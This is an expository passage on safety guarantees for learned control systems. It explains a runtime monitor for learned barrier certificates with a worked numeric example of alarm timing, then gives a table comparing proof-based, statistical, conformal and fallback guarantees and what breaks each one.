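An alarm can also come too late. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, monitor a certificate, a function of the state that should not rise on average and is at least 1 at every unsafe state. Unlike the certificates of Abate, which a solver checks against a full model, this one comes from data and may be wrong. Their monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it at each step by

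1 + λ × (change in the certificate's value),

where λ controls how strongly the score reacts. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 1/α. If the certificate is valid, this happens in at most a share α of runs.

For α = 5%, the alarm sounds when the score reaches 20. Suppose the certificate starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 per step. With λ = 5, the alarm sounds after eight steps, when the certificate's value is 0.8. With λ = 1, it sounds after 32 steps, although the value passed 1 after ten. The guarantee limits only false alarms, and Cao and colleagues say that the monitor does not predict when the system will become unsafe. When they connected it to an emergency intervention for a robot that follows camera images and spoken or written instructions, it reduced the number of unsafe runs, adding 0.43 milliseconds per step.

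### The guarantees compared

| Guarantee | What it covers | What it relies on | What invalidates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof over a set | Every run from the set, including rare and hostile inputs | A correct model of the network and its environment | Inputs or disturbances outside the set |
| Share of feasible hidden states | One action in one situation | An accurate classifier and training histories that resemble those in service | New histories, or bad states that occur more often than their share suggests |
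| Runs without a failure | The failure rate of complete runs of the tested length | Independent runs under the conditions of service | Changed conditions, longer runs or an attacker |
| Conformal regions | The system's state throughout a run, with a stated probability | Recorded and future runs from the same distribution | New disturbances, or a new controller if the model is inaccurate |
| Monitor with a proven fallback | The safety of the system, whatever the network does | A proven recovery region and time, correct measurements and a switch in time | Physical effects missing from the proof, or a late switch |
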